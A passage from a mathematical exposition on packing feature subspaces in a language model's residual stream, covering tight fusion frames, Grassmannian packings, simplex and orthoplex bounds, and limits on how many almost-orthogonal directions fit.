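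The calculation assumes that values average to zero. This holds for days spaced evenly around a circle, but not for a feature that takes only positive values or for the intensity axis that turns the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral into something like cones. When the averages are not zero, the expected error has an extra term for each pair of interfering features, because their average contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. These terms mostly cancel if the subspaces have random orientations, but they add up if many features have a component along one common direction, and the error can then be much larger than the table shows.

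### Unequal weights

Real features differ in strength and in how often they are active. If w_i² is the average energy per dimension of feature i, the average energy that feature j adds to the readout of feature i is w_j² tr(P_i P_j). The potential multiplies this by w_i² and sums over all pairs, so an error in reading a strong or frequent feature counts more than the same error in reading a weak or rare one.

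Heineken and colleagues give the general form of the bound. For subspaces of dimensions k_1, …, k_N,

tr(S²) ≥ (Σ_i w_i² k_i)² / d

with equality only for tight fusion frames. Subtracting the terms for i = j, as Bachoc and Ehler do, leaves a lower bound on the weighted interference between different features:

Σ_{i≠j} w_i² w_j² tr(P_i P_j) ≥ (Σ_i w_i² k_i)² / d − Σ_i w_i⁴ k_i

No arrangement is tight if one weight is too large. In a tight fusion frame, tr(S P_i) equals A k_i. The same trace is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w_i² k_i, the contribution of subspace i itself. Hence w_i² cannot exceed A, and Heineken and colleagues call the resulting condition the fundamental inequality:

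max_i w_i² ≤ (1/d) Σ_j w_j² k_j

When a feature breaks this inequality, the minimum potential is higher. Massey and colleagues show that an arrangement reaches this minimum only if the strongest features have subspaces orthogonal to all the others and the remaining features form a tight fusion frame in the dimensions left over. For example, suppose three features each occupy a line in the plane, with squared weights of 4, 1 and 1. A tight arrangement would require A = 6/2 = 3, which is less than the strongest feature's squared weight of 4. The best arrangement gives the strong feature its own axis and puts both weak features on the perpendicular axis. Its potential is 16 + 4 = 20, compared with 36/2 = 18 for a tight arrangement if one were possible.

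This gives a rough rule for the running case. If all features have the same energy when active, and feature i is active on a fraction p_i of inputs, then w_i² is proportional to p_i/k, and the inequality becomes p_i ≤ sk/d. The threshold is 1.2% of inputs for lines, 2.4% for planes and 4.9% for four-dimensional subspaces. The average feature is active on a fraction s/N of inputs, or 0.08%, so a feature gets a private subspace only if it is more than Nk/d times as frequent as the average. This factor is the redundancy, which is 16 for lines, 32 for planes and 64 for four-dimensional subspaces. The threshold depends on how the potential weights errors, so it would be different for a network that needed readouts to be equally accurate for common and rare features.

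Massey and colleagues also consider the opposite problem, in which the subspaces are fixed and the weights may vary while the trace of S stays at 1. The best weights can then be zero for some subspaces. For instance, if two lines in the plane are perpendicular and a third lies between them, dropping the third gives perfectly even coverage.

### Unequal dimensions

A model probably stores a mixture of lines, planes and larger subspaces. If each active feature still has an energy of 1, and the arrangement spreads this energy evenly over the space, the expected error energy in the readout of feature i is about (s − 1)k_i/d, where k_i is the dimension of that feature. The dimensions of the interfering features do not affect this error, because an active feature has one unit of energy whether it is a line or a plane.

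A circle's extra dimension gives it a larger typical error than a line, even if nearly every other feature in the stream is a line. With 49 lines active alongside it, a circle has a typical error of 15.5%, the same as it would have among 49 planes, while a line read out alongside the same 49 lines has an error of 10.9%. If every coordinate instead carries one unit of energy, so that a plane has an energy of 2, the error energy relative to the energy of the feature being read equals the number of other active dimensions divided by d, for both lines and planes.

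### When tight fusion frames exist

Köhldorfer and colleagues note that a tight frame of N equal-length vectors exists whenever N is at least d. The analogous claim is false for larger subspaces, and the smallest counterexample is two planes in three dimensions. With unit weights, tightness would require P_1 + P_2 to be 4/3 times the identity. P_2 would then have eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, but a projection's eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. Any two planes in three dimensions share a line, so their total overlap is at least 1, which is above the lower bound of 2/3 on the average.

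Changing the weights doesn't help. Massey and colleagues prove that in any tight fusion frame, if the dimensions of all subspaces but one add up to less than d, the remaining subspace must be orthogonal to all the others. The two planes cannot meet this requirement, and neither can three 3-dimensional subspaces in seven dimensions or three 4-dimensional subspaces in nine.

This obstacle arises only when the subspaces barely cover the space. In the running case, a tight fusion frame is easy to construct from 2,048 mutually orthogonal planes that span the 4,096 dimensions, for which S is the identity. Rotating this set leaves S unchanged, so 32 sets, each rotated differently, give 65,536 planes with S = 32 I. The same construction works with 16 sets of 4,096 lines or 64 sets of 1,024 four-dimensional subspaces. The lower bound on the average is therefore exact for all three values of k.

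Massey and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for general dimensions and weights. The conditions are inequalities that go back to work by Horn and Klyachko on the eigenvalues of sums of matrices, and the combinatorial calculations needed to find them quickly become impractical. Köhldorfer and colleagues still write that no necessary and sufficient conditions are known for subspaces of arbitrary dimensions, but they probably mean conditions that can be checked directly from the dimensions.

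### Noise and lost subspaces

Kutyniok and colleagues studied what tightness contributes when the readouts themselves are unreliable. In their model, x is a random vector with a known covariance, each subspace provides the measurement P_i x plus random noise of equal variance in every direction, and the best linear estimator combines all the measurements into an estimate of x. If every coordinate of x has variance σ_x² and the noise has variance σ_n² per coordinate, a tight fusion frame gives a mean squared error of

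d σ_n² σ_x² / (σ_n² + σ_x² Nk/d)

Redundancy therefore averages out the noise. When signal and noise have equal variance, the error is 50% of the signal's variance at a redundancy of 1 and about 3% at a redundancy of 32.

Kutyniok and colleagues conclude that tight fusion frames minimise this error for any covariance, but their proof compares arrangements with the same upper bound B. If we instead fix the number of subspaces and their dimension, tight fusion frames minimise the error when x varies equally in all directions. When x varies more in some directions, an arrangement that covers those directions more densely can have a smaller error than a tight one.

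They then asked what happens if some measurements go missing and the estimator carries on as though they were zero, without adjusting to the loss. Here they assume that x varies equally in all directions and that the fusion frame is tight. Losing one subspace adds an error proportional to its dimension, so equal dimensions make every single loss equally costly. The best common dimension is either the smallest that still covers the space or the largest that practical constraints allow, depending on the level of noise. Losing subspaces i and j together adds

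2α² [ (σ_x² + σ_n²) k + σ_x² tr(P_i P_j) ]

where α = σ_x² / (σ_x² Nk/d + σ_n²). Total overlap appears here as an extra cost, because two overlapping subspaces carry partly the same information, and losing both removes it twice. For the nine planes in six dimensions, with both variances equal to 1, the error is 1.5 with all the measurements, 1.75 after one loss and 2.06 after two. Of the final increase, 0.06 comes from the overlap.

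Any pair might go missing, so the safest tight fusion frame is one in which all pairs have the same total overlap. Kutyniok and colleagues show that such a frame is still the safest with three or more losses. These frames are also optimal Grassmannian packings. The theorem is about recovering the whole vector x from many measurements of it. It doesn't show that a network could read each feature separately, which is harder because every other active feature then counts as noise.

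### What an average leaves out

Two tight arrangements can have the same average overlap but very different overlaps between individual pairs. Kutyniok and colleagues construct 40 planes in eight dimensions that form a tight fusion frame with redundancy 10. Each plane is orthogonal to 12 of the others and has a total overlap of 2/3 with each of the remaining 27. The average over all pairs is about 0.46, which equals the lower bound, but no pair has that value.

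In a more extreme version of the running case, the 32 sets of orthogonal planes all coincide instead of being rotated, so each of 2,048 planes holds 32 features. S is still 32 times the identity, and the average overlap is still the least possible. If 50 features are active, a given active feature is alone in its plane on about 98% of inputs, and its readout is then perfect. On the other 2%, at least one other feature is active in the same plane, and the error is typically as large as the signal. With rotated sets, almost every input has a moderate error of around 15% of the signal. The mean squared error is 0.023 for both designs.

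Which of the two is better depends on what the network does with the readout. A small error on every input may be harmless if a later nonlinear step can remove it, but if two features share a plane, no readout of that plane alone can separate them. The pairs of opposite directions in *Toy Models of Superposition* are a milder case, because a ReLU can separate the two features of a pair unless both are active. Four features, two on each of two perpendicular lines, form a tight fusion frame in which each feature overlaps completely with one other and not at all with the remaining two.

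Averaging over pairs also assumes that any two features are equally likely to be active together. A network could have less interference than the bound suggests by making features that often occur together orthogonal and letting features that never occur together overlap. It would have more if related features had similar subspaces. Trained models do distribute overlap unevenly. The average cannot rule out a single pair with an overlap close to k, so a guarantee for every pair requires a bound on the closest two subspaces.

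## The least possible overlap of the closest pair, and arrangements that reach it

A Grassmannian packing arranges N subspaces of dimension k so that the smallest chordal distance between any two is as large as possible. Since d_c² = k − tr(P_i P_j), this is the same as minimizing the largest total overlap. The name comes from the Grassmannian, the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Sloane took up the problem after the statistician Dianne Cook asked how to arrange, say, 48 planes in four dimensions. With Conway and Hardin, he turned it into the older problem of spreading points over a sphere.

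### Subspaces as points on a sphere

Lines in the plane show how this works. The projection matrix of a line at angle θ, minus half the identity, is

½ [cos 2θ, sin 2θ; sin 2θ, −cos 2θ]

The entries of this matrix depend on θ only through cos 2θ and sin 2θ, so each line becomes a point on a circle at angle 2θ. Perpendicular lines become opposite points. Three lines at 60 degrees to each other become the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four lines at steps of 45 degrees become the corners of a square.

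In general, let Q_i = P_i − (k/d) I, which has trace zero. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and the condition on the trace removes one, so Q_i is a point in a space of D = d(d+1)/2 − 1 dimensions. Its squared length is k(d − k)/d for every subspace, so all the points lie on one sphere. The dot product of two points is

tr(Q_i Q_j) = tr(P_i P_j) − k²/d

Two points are therefore at right angles when the total overlap of their subspaces is k²/d, the average for random subspaces, and their dot product is negative when the overlap is smaller.

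Sloane and his collaborators first saw this numerically. For each packing in a library of good ones, they computed the smallest dimension in which points could have the same pairwise distances as the subspaces. It was always d(d+1)/2 − 1, whatever the value of k, and this led them to the projection matrices.

The subspaces fill only a thin part of the sphere. Specifying a subspace takes k(d − k) numbers. For a plane in 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,188, while D is 8,390,655. Any limit on points on the sphere also applies to subspaces, but an arrangement of points that reaches the limit may not correspond to any arrangement of subspaces.

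### The simplex and orthoplex bounds

R. A. Rankin's bounds limit how far apart N points on a sphere can be. Here the sphere has squared radius R² = k(d − k)/d. The proof of the first bound takes three steps.

1. The sum of the N points has a squared length of at least zero. Multiplying it out gives N R² + Σ_{i≠j} tr(Q_i Q_j) ≥ 0.
2. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the average dot product is at least −R²/(N − 1). The largest dot product is at least as large as the average.
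3. The squared chordal distance is half the squared straight-line distance, or R² − tr(Q_i Q_j). For the closest pair it is therefore at most R² + R²/(N − 1).

This is the simplex bound:

d_c² ≤ k(d − k)N / (d(N − 1))

The simplex bound is reached when the points form a regular simplex, meaning they are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. In terms of total overlap, the bound is that at least one pair must overlap by k(Nk − d)/(d(N − 1)) or more. This is the same value as the least average overlap derived from the fusion frame potential, so the simplex bound adds only that the largest overlap cannot be below the average.

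The orthoplex bound uses the dimension of the sphere as well. In D dimensions, at most D + 1 points can have negative dot products with one another. To see this, take one of the points and remove from every other point its component along that one. All these components are negative multiples of the same vector, so removing them subtracts a positive number from each remaining dot product, which stays negative. This leaves one point fewer in one dimension fewer. Repeating the step eventually leads to a line, where only two points, one on each side of zero, can have a negative product. So when N is larger than D + 1 = d(d+1)/2, some pair has a dot product of at least zero, and

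d_c² ≤ k(d − k)/d

Some pair then has a total overlap of at least k²/d. An orthoplex is the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron, with two opposite points on each of D perpendicular axes.

### The floor on the worst overlap

Recall that the total overlap of any pair is at most kδ², where δ is the worst overlap. Combined with the simplex bound, this gives

δ² ≥ (Nk − d) / (d(N − 1))

and for N above d(d+1)/2 the orthoplex bound gives δ² ≥ k/d. Dhillon and colleagues derived the first of these inequalities, in the form of an upper limit on the sine of the smallest angle.

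As N grows, the floor on δ rises towards √(k/d). For the running case of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the floor is 0.0151 for lines (limit 0.0156), 0.0217 for planes (limit 0.0221) and 0.0310 for four-dimensional subspaces (limit 0.0313). The floor depends only on N and the ratio d/k, so for the same N, four-dimensional features in a stream of width 4,096 have the same floor as lines in a stream of width 1,024.

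The guarantee considered earlier needs 49δ to stay below 0.5 when 50 features are active. At these floors, 49δ is 0.74 for lines, 1.07 for planes and 1.52 for four-dimensional subspaces, so no arrangement of 65,536 features can provide the guarantee.

### Which arrangements reach the bounds

Reaching the simplex bound requires equality in both of the first two steps above. The points must sum to zero, so Σ_i P_i is a multiple of the identity and the fusion frame is tight. All pairs of points must also have the same dot product, so the subspaces must be equichordal, meaning that every pair is the same chordal distance apart. Kutyniok and colleagues prove that the bound is reached exactly when both conditions hold. A simplex in D dimensions has at most D + 1 corners, so an equichordal tight fusion frame has at most d(d+1)/2 subspaces.

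Reaching the floor on δ also requires the principal angles within each pair to be equal, so the subspaces must be equi-isoclinic as well as tight. King (2019), in *Constructing Subspace Packings from Other Packings*, distinguishes an intermediate condition, called strongly simplicial, in which every pair has the same list of angles but the angles in the list may differ. The six planes in four dimensions with angles of 90 and about 27 degrees between every pair meet this condition, and they reach the simplex bound but not the floor on δ.

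A packing can reach the orthoplex bound only if N is at most 2D, and King points out that such a packing need not be tight. If it has exactly 2D subspaces, the points must come in opposite pairs. Opposite points satisfy P_i + P_j = (2k/d) I, which is possible only if k = d/2, since otherwise P_j would have eigenvalues other than 0 and 1. So 2D features of dimension less than d/2 cannot reach the bound. This rules out 54 three-dimensional subspaces in seven dimensions, a case that Sloane listed as open in 1998.

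For most values of d, k and N below the limit, it is hard to determine whether an equichordal tight fusion frame exists. Conway, Hardin and Sloane found many apparent examples by computer, accurate to several decimal places, but a close approximation does not prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Cohn, Kumar and Minton (2015), in *Optimal Simplices and Codes in Projective Spaces*, gave proofs for subspaces in up to eight dimensions. They wrote the conditions as polynomial equations, started from an approximate solution, and applied a version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which guarantees an exact solution within a stated distance if the equations are well behaved near the starting point. In their calculations, every coordinate of the exact solution lies within 10⁻⁹ of the approximate one.

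They also explain why examples are so common. Each subspace has k(d − k) free parameters, the conditions impose a certain number of equations, and rotating a whole arrangement does not produce a new one. After subtracting the equations and the rotations from the parameters,

Nk(d − k) − N(N − 3)/2 − d² + 1

parameters are left over. When this number is positive, solutions should usually exist. For planes in eight dimensions it reaches zero at N = 21 and is −8 at N = 22. Equichordal tight fusion frames of planes in eight dimensions do exist for every N from 4 to 21. One with 28 planes also exists, through a special symmetric construction.

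If the same count holds at d = 4096, equichordal tight fusion frames should exist for roughly 2,400 to 14,000 planes and for roughly 1,060 to 31,700 four-dimensional subspaces. Both ranges fall short of 65,536, so an arrangement of 65,536 planes or four-dimensional subspaces that reaches the simplex bound would need a special symmetry. For lines, the count is never positive, and no arrangement of 65,536 lines reaches the bound, because more than 2d lines can have equal angles only if 1/δ is an odd integer, and here it would be 66.1.

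### Planes in four dimensions

For planes in four dimensions, k(d − k)/d is 1, so the simplex bound is d_c² ≤ N/(N − 1). It can be reached for N up to 10. From N = 11, the orthoplex bound, d_c² ≤ 1, applies. D is 9, so a full orthoplex has 2D = 18 planes.

Sloane reports ten planes that form a regular simplex, with d_c² = 10/9 and a total overlap of 8/9 for every pair. According to Cohn and colleagues, the simplex bound is attainable for every N up to 10 except 9. For nine planes, the best packing that Sloane and his collaborators found has d_c² = 1.1231, just below the bound of 1.125. Cohn and colleagues saw similar gaps at one below the maximum size in two other spaces and have no explanation for them.

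Eighteen planes reach the orthoplex bound. In coordinates, with e_1 to e_4 for the axes, one such set contains:

- the six planes that contain two of the axes, such as the plane of e_1 and e_2;
- the twelve planes with a basis of the form e_1 ± e_2 and e_3 ± e_4, where the four axes may be paired in any of three ways and each sign chosen separately.

The plane of e_1 and e_2 is orthogonal to the plane of e_3 and e_4. It shares a line with eight of the others, such as the plane of e_1 and e_3, or the plane of e_1 + e_2 and e_3 + e_4. It makes two angles of 45 degrees with each of the remaining eight. Its total overlap is 0 with the orthogonal plane and 1 with each of the other sixteen, as 1 + 0 for the planes that share a line with it and ½ + ½ for those at 45 degrees. Every other plane in the set has the same relations to the rest.

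This packing is optimal under chordal distance, but its worst overlap is 1, the highest possible, because some of its planes share a line. If two features occupied such planes, a movement along the shared line could have come from either feature. The lower bound on δ for 18 planes is √(2/4), or about 0.71, and a packing chosen for its chordal distance may have a δ far above that.

Can the ten planes that reach the simplex bound also reach the floor on δ? They would have to be equi-isoclinic, with both cosines equal to 2/3 for every pair. A theorem by Lemmens and Seidel, which Dhillon and colleagues quote, limits the number of equi-isoclinic subspaces to

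d(d+1)/2 − k(k+1)/2 + 1

which is 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 for planes in four dimensions. So the ten planes cannot reach the floor, and neither can any other set of nine or more. The limit may be generous, since Lemmens and Seidel did not believe it to be sharp. It also shows that the 28 three-dimensional subspaces in seven dimensions that Kutyniok and colleagues construct, which reach the simplex bound, cannot reach the floor on δ, because the limit there is 23.

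### Searching by alternating projection

When no construction is known, a computer can search for good packings. Dhillon and colleagues work with the Gram matrix, which has Nk rows and columns and contains the k × k block U_i^T U_j in position (i, j). A matrix is the Gram matrix of a packing with total overlap of at most μ² for every pair if it satisfies two sets of conditions:

- Structure. The matrix is symmetric, its diagonal blocks are identity matrices, and the squared entries of every other block add up to at most μ².
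- Spectrum. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to Nk.

Each set is easy to enforce separately, so the algorithm alternates between them.

1. Choose a target μ, either from the best packing known or from the simplex bound.
2. Draw N random subspaces, rejecting any that nearly coincides with an earlier one, and compute their Gram matrix.
3. Enforce the structure. Replace the diagonal blocks with identity matrices, and shrink every block whose squared entries add up to more than μ² until they add up to exactly μ².
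4. Enforce the spectrum. Compute the eigenvalues, keep the largest d, shift them all by the same amount and set any that become negative to zero, with the shift chosen so that the total is Nk.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, up to 5,000 times.
6. Rescale the result so that its diagonal blocks are exactly identity matrices, and factor it to recover the bases U_i.

To search for a small worst overlap instead, step 3 caps the singular values of each block at a target δ. Steps 3 and 4 each move to the nearest matrix that satisfies their own conditions, so the distance between the two sequences of matrices never increases. That distance may not shrink to zero, because the matrices with at most d nonzero eigenvalues do not form a convex set and the search can get stuck.

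These are some of the results for planes in four dimensions. The columns for δ come from separate searches.

| N | Upper bound on d_c² | Best d_c², Sloane | Best d_c², Dhillon and colleagues | Floor on δ | Smallest δ, Dhillon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3333 | 1.3333 | 1.3333 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 6 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 | 0.632 | 0.756 |
| 8 | 1.1429 | 1.1429 | 1.1423 | 0.655 | 0.846 |
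| 10 | 1.1111 | 1.1111 | 1.1111 | 0.667 | 0.860 |
| 18 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9992 | 0.707 | not searched |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 0.9091 | 0.8225 | 0.707 | not searched |

Under chordal distance, the search comes within 0.002 of the best packings known for up to 18 planes, but does worse for larger numbers of planes. It does particularly poorly when the best arrangement is a larger one with some members removed. In five dimensions, for example, it found 20 lines with a smallest angle of 60 degrees. For 19 lines its best angle was 58.2 degrees, although deleting any one of the 20 would have given 60.

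The results for worst overlap are much further from the floor, but the search is not reliable enough to show that the floor is out of reach for more than four planes. For nine planes in six dimensions, the smallest worst overlap it found was 0.600. Kutyniok and colleagues construct nine planes in the same space with angles of 60 degrees throughout, so their worst overlap is 0.5, which is exactly the floor. For eight or nine three-dimensional subspaces in six dimensions, the search always ended with two subspaces that share a line, even when it started from an arrangement without any shared lines. A value above the floor in the table therefore means only that the search found no arrangement that reaches the floor. Proving that none exists requires a theorem such as Lemmens and Seidel's.

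Dhillon and colleagues warn that the method may do badly when the dimension or the number of subspaces is large. For 65,536 planes, each iteration would have to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a Gram matrix with 131,072 rows. Good packings at the size of a language model therefore have to be constructed algebraically.

### Algebraic constructions

One simple construction turns lines into larger subspaces. Take a line in the direction u = (u_1, u_2, u_3) and replace it with the plane in six dimensions that has the basis vectors

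(u_1, 0, u_2, 0, u_3, 0) and (0, u_1, 0, u_2, 0, u_3)

For two lines with unit vectors u and v, the 2 × 2 matrix of dot products between the corresponding planes is u·v times the identity, so both principal angles between the planes equal the angle between the lines. The six diagonals of an icosahedron are all 63.4 degrees apart, which gives a worst overlap of 0.447, the lowest possible for six lines in three dimensions. The construction turns them into six planes in six dimensions with the same worst overlap, which is also the lowest possible.

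King proves a general version, in which r copies of each coordinate, rather than two, turn N subspaces of dimension k in d dimensions into N subspaces of dimension rk in rd dimensions. Every principal angle appears r times, and the new arrangement is tight, equichordal or equi-isoclinic exactly when the old one is. Optimality under the orthoplex bound is not preserved, because the bound applies only when N is above d(d+1)/2, and copying raises d but not N. The construction explains why the floor depends on d/k, since any arrangement of lines in 1,024 dimensions gives an arrangement of four-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions with the same δ.

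Two families of arrangements reach the bounds with as many subspaces as each bound allows. If p is 3 or a prime one less than a multiple of 8, there are p(p + 1)/2 subspaces of dimension (p − 1)/2 in p dimensions that reach the simplex bound. The 28 subspaces in seven dimensions are the case p = 7. If d is a power of 2, there are (d − 1)(d + 2) subspaces of dimension d/2 in d dimensions that reach the orthoplex bound. Sloane and his collaborators build these by starting from the subspace spanned by half of the coordinate axes and applying every transformation in a Clifford group, which contains certain permutations of the axes, sign changes and a rotation that mixes all the coordinates evenly. This gives 18 planes in four dimensions and 70 four-dimensional subspaces in eight. But the subspaces in both families have about half as many dimensions as the whole space, while a feature in a language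 model would have only a tiny fraction as many.

### An arrangement for the running case

The previous section built tight fusion frames from several sets of mutually orthogonal subspaces, each rotated differently. With well-chosen rotations, every two subspaces from different sets overlap equally, and δ comes very close to the floor. Bases of single vectors with this property are called mutually unbiased. The following construction works for all three values of k.

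The construction uses the finite field with 64 elements, a set of 64 symbols that can be added, multiplied and divided like ordinary numbers, except that adding any symbol to itself gives 0. For each symbol u, the sum u + u² + u⁴ + u⁸ + u¹⁶ + u³² is either 0 or 1. The function χ(u) is +1 if the sum is 0 and −1 if it is 1. It satisfies χ(u + v) = χ(u)χ(v) and takes the values +1 and −1 equally often.

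Since 4,096 is 64², we can label the coordinates of the stream with pairs (x, y) of field elements. For every choice of three field elements a, b and c, there is a unit vector whose entry at (x, y) is

χ(axy + bx + cy) / 64

1. Two different vectors with the same a are orthogonal. The terms in xy cancel in their dot product, which leaves a sum of signs over all x multiplied by a sum of signs over all y, and at least one of these sums is zero. The 4,096 vectors that share a value of a therefore form an orthonormal basis.
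2. For vectors with different values a and a′, fix x and add up over y first. The sum is 64 if (a + a′)x + c + c′ = 0 and zero otherwise. Exactly one x satisfies this equation, so the dot product is ±64/4096, or ±1/64.

With 16 values of a, this gives 65,536 lines with a worst overlap of 1/64.

To build planes (k = 2) and four-dimensional subspaces (k = 4), we split each basis into groups of k vectors, and each group spans one subspace. Let T be a set of k field elements that is closed under addition, and put the vector (b, c) in the same group as all vectors (b + s, c + as) with s in T. For k = 4, T consists of the four solutions of s⁴ = s. For k = 2, it contains 0 and one element s with χ(s²) = −1. The k × k matrix between two groups with different values of a has entries ±1/64. Working out the signs shows that the entry for s and s′ has sign χ(ss′) times a factor that depends only on s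 and a factor that depends only on s′. The rows are therefore orthogonal, and every singular value is √k/64.

Planes need 32 values of a to reach 65,536, and four-dimensional subspaces need all 64.

| k | Floor on δ for N = 65,536 | δ in this arrangement | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01513 | 0.01563 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.02175 | 0.02210 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.03101 | 0.03125 | 0.8% |

The arrangements are also tight, so they have the least possible average overlap. Random subspaces were almost as good as the best arrangement on average overlap, but their closest pair overlaps much more. Among the roughly two billion pairs formed by 65,536 random lines, the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.1, six times the value in the table.

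Much larger arrangements are possible for lines. Kerdock sets, which come from coding theory, give 2,049 mutually unbiased bases in 4,096 dimensions. Sloane connects these sets to the same Clifford groups. The bases contain 8,392,704 lines with a worst overlap of 1/64. Because there are slightly more than d(d+1)/2 lines, the orthoplex bound applies, and these lines reach it exactly.

### Where the bounds stop depending on N

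Rearranging the floor gives a limit on the number of subspaces for a given worst overlap:

N ≤ d(1 − δ²) / (k − dδ²)

provided that δ is below √(k/d). For δ = 0.01, roughly the value that keeps 49δ below 0.5, this allows at most 6,936 lines, 2,575 planes or 1,140 four-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions. Without any overlap, the numbers are 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024. With so strict a tolerance, a stream can hold few more features than it could if they were all orthogonal.

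As δ approaches √(k/d), the denominator goes to zero and the limit on N grows rapidly, until the orthoplex bound caps it at d(d+1)/2, or about 8.4 million. Once δ reaches √(k/d), neither bound limits N. For planes, the lower bound on δ changes with N as follows.

| Planes stored (N) | Floor on δ |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.01563 |
| 16,384 | 0.02067 |
| 65,536 | 0.02175 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.02208 |
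| above 8,390,656 | 0.02210 |

Most of the rise in the floor happens before N reaches a few times d/k. Beyond 8,390,656 planes, the floor stays constant.

The true minimum of δ keeps rising as N grows, because only so many subspaces can stay a given distance apart. For planes in four dimensions, the upper limit on d_c² is 1 for every N above 10, but the best known packings fall to 0.909 for 19 planes and to 0.667 for the 48 planes that Cook asked about. No packing can reach the limit when N exceeds 2D, which is 18 in four dimensions and 16,781,310 in 4,096, but this doesn't determine how far below the limit the best packing must be.

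The Clifford groups also produce arrangements with far more members and much larger overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions they give about 10²⁴ lines with a smallest angle of 45 degrees, so δ is 0.71. The lower bound on δ for that many lines is still 1/64.

Other methods do give limits on N for larger overlaps. Linear programming bounds, which Philippe Delsarte developed for error-correcting codes, use the fact that certain polynomials in the squared cosines have nonnegative sums over all pairs in an arrangement. Bachoc, Coulangeon and Nebe extended the method to real subspaces. *Bounds for codes and designs in complex subspaces* (Roy, 2018) extended it to complex subspaces and limits the size of arrangements with only a few different total overlaps. The simplex bound is the simplest case of this method.

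To estimate capacity, we first need to choose δ, the largest overlap the readout tolerates. If δ is below √(k/d), the simplex and orthoplex bounds give an upper limit on N, and the arrangements above show that this limit is nearly achievable. An overlap of 0.1 is more than four times √(k/d) for planes in this stream, so at that tolerance the number of subspaces that fit has to be estimated another way.

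## How many subspaces fit at a given tolerance

Nobody knows the exact largest number N of subspaces that fit at a tolerance δ above √(k/d), where the simplex and orthoplex bounds no longer apply. Constructions and probabilistic arguments give lower bounds on N, and separate arguments give upper bounds. Lines (k = 1) are the simplest case, and most results for larger subspaces build on them.

### How many lines are sure to fit

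The absolute value of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions exceeds δ with probability at most 2 exp(−dδ²/2). This bound is enough to prove that a large arrangement exists.

1. Draw N directions at random. They form about N²/2 pairs.
2. The expected number of pairs whose cosine exceeds δ is then at most N² exp(−dδ²/2).
3. If this number is below 1, some draws contain no such pair. An arrangement of about exp(dδ²/4) lines with worst overlap δ must therefore exist.

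For d = 4096 this gives 28,000 lines at δ = 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at δ = 0.2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random directions in the same way to show that the number of one-dimensional features can grow exponentially with layer width.

Papers on superposition usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this fact. Its common form states that a linear map can take any N points into d dimensions and change every squared distance by at most a fraction ε, provided that d > 8 ln(N)/ε². Applied to the axes of an N-dimensional space and the origin, the lemma produces N directions with cosines of at most 2ε/(1 − ε). This number also grows exponentially with d, but the exponent is roughly dδ²/32 instead of dδ²/4, because the lemma has to work for any set of points and ε must be about half of δ. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*,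 Luisto (2025) applied the lemma to a stream of width 768 and obtained a guarantee of 13 directions at a tolerance of about 1/3, although 768 directions can be exactly orthogonal. At a tolerance of 0.1, Luisto finds that the guarantee exceeds the size of an orthogonal basis only once the width reaches about 30,000. For d = 4096 and δ = 0.1, the lemma guarantees two directions.

Adding lines one at a time also improves on the random draw. Suppose N lines meet the tolerance and no further line can join them. Every line in the space then has a cosine above δ with at least one of the N. If each of the N lines rules out a fraction p of all lines, Np must be at least 1, so N is at least 1/p. Coding theorists call this the Gilbert–Varshamov argument. It roughly squares the earlier count, because a new line has to avoid only the N existing ones, whereas a random draw has to meet the tolerance for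 all N²/2 pairs at once. For d = 4096 and δ = 0.1, p is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at least 7 billion lines fit.

Even this lower bound can be well below what is possible. For width 768 and δ = 0.1 it guarantees about 180 lines, while Luisto puts the number simulations can reach between 10³ and 10⁵.

### How many lines cannot fit

Comparing areas gives only a very loose upper bound on N. Each direction has a pair of opposite caps on the unit sphere, and the caps of different directions cannot overlap, so their total area cannot exceed the sphere's. Luisto calculates that for d = 4096 this allows 10⁷¹¹ directions at δ = 0.1. It also allows 10⁶¹⁸ directions at δ = 0, where the true maximum is 4,096. The bound is loose because caps in high dimensions leave nearly all of the sphere uncovered, however one arranges them.

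Noga Alon's theorem on matrices close to the identity gives a better bound. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) quotes it in a form that applies directly to this problem.

1. Put the dot products of N unit vectors into an N × N matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, its other entries are at most δ in absolute value, and its rank is at most d.
2. The eigenvalue argument behind the fusion frame bound works for any symmetric matrix of rank at most d. Here it gives N² ≤ d(N + N(N − 1)δ²), which is the simplex bound for k = 1 and sets no limit once δ reaches 1/√d.
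3. Replace every entry of the matrix by its p-th power. The new entries are again dot products, between longer vectors whose coordinates are products of p coordinates of the original vectors. These longer vectors span at most D = (d + p − 1)! / (p! (d − 1)!) dimensions.
4. The entries off the diagonal are now at most δ^p, so step 2 applies again with D in place of d and δ^p in place of δ. It limits N as soon as p is large enough to make Dδ^(2p) less than 1.

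The power needed is about e·dδ², where e is 2.718, and the resulting limit has the form

N ≤ exp(C d δ² log(1/δ))

for some constant C, when δ lies between 1/√d and 1/2. Up to the factor log(1/δ), the exponent matches that of the random construction. Garg and colleagues accordingly describe Alon's result as a near-optimal converse to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

The constant matters a lot at the size of a real model. For d = 4096 and δ = 0.1, the smallest usable power, p = 110, gives a limit of about 10²²⁰ lines. Linear programming bounds replace the single power with a better polynomial in the cosines. *Bounds for Codes in Products of Spaces, Grassmann and Stiefel Manifolds* (Bachoc, Ben-Haim and Litsyn, 2017) quotes the version for lines, whose exponent for small δ is close to (dδ²/2)(ln(2/δ) + ½). This bound holds in the limit of large d, so the values below are approximate.

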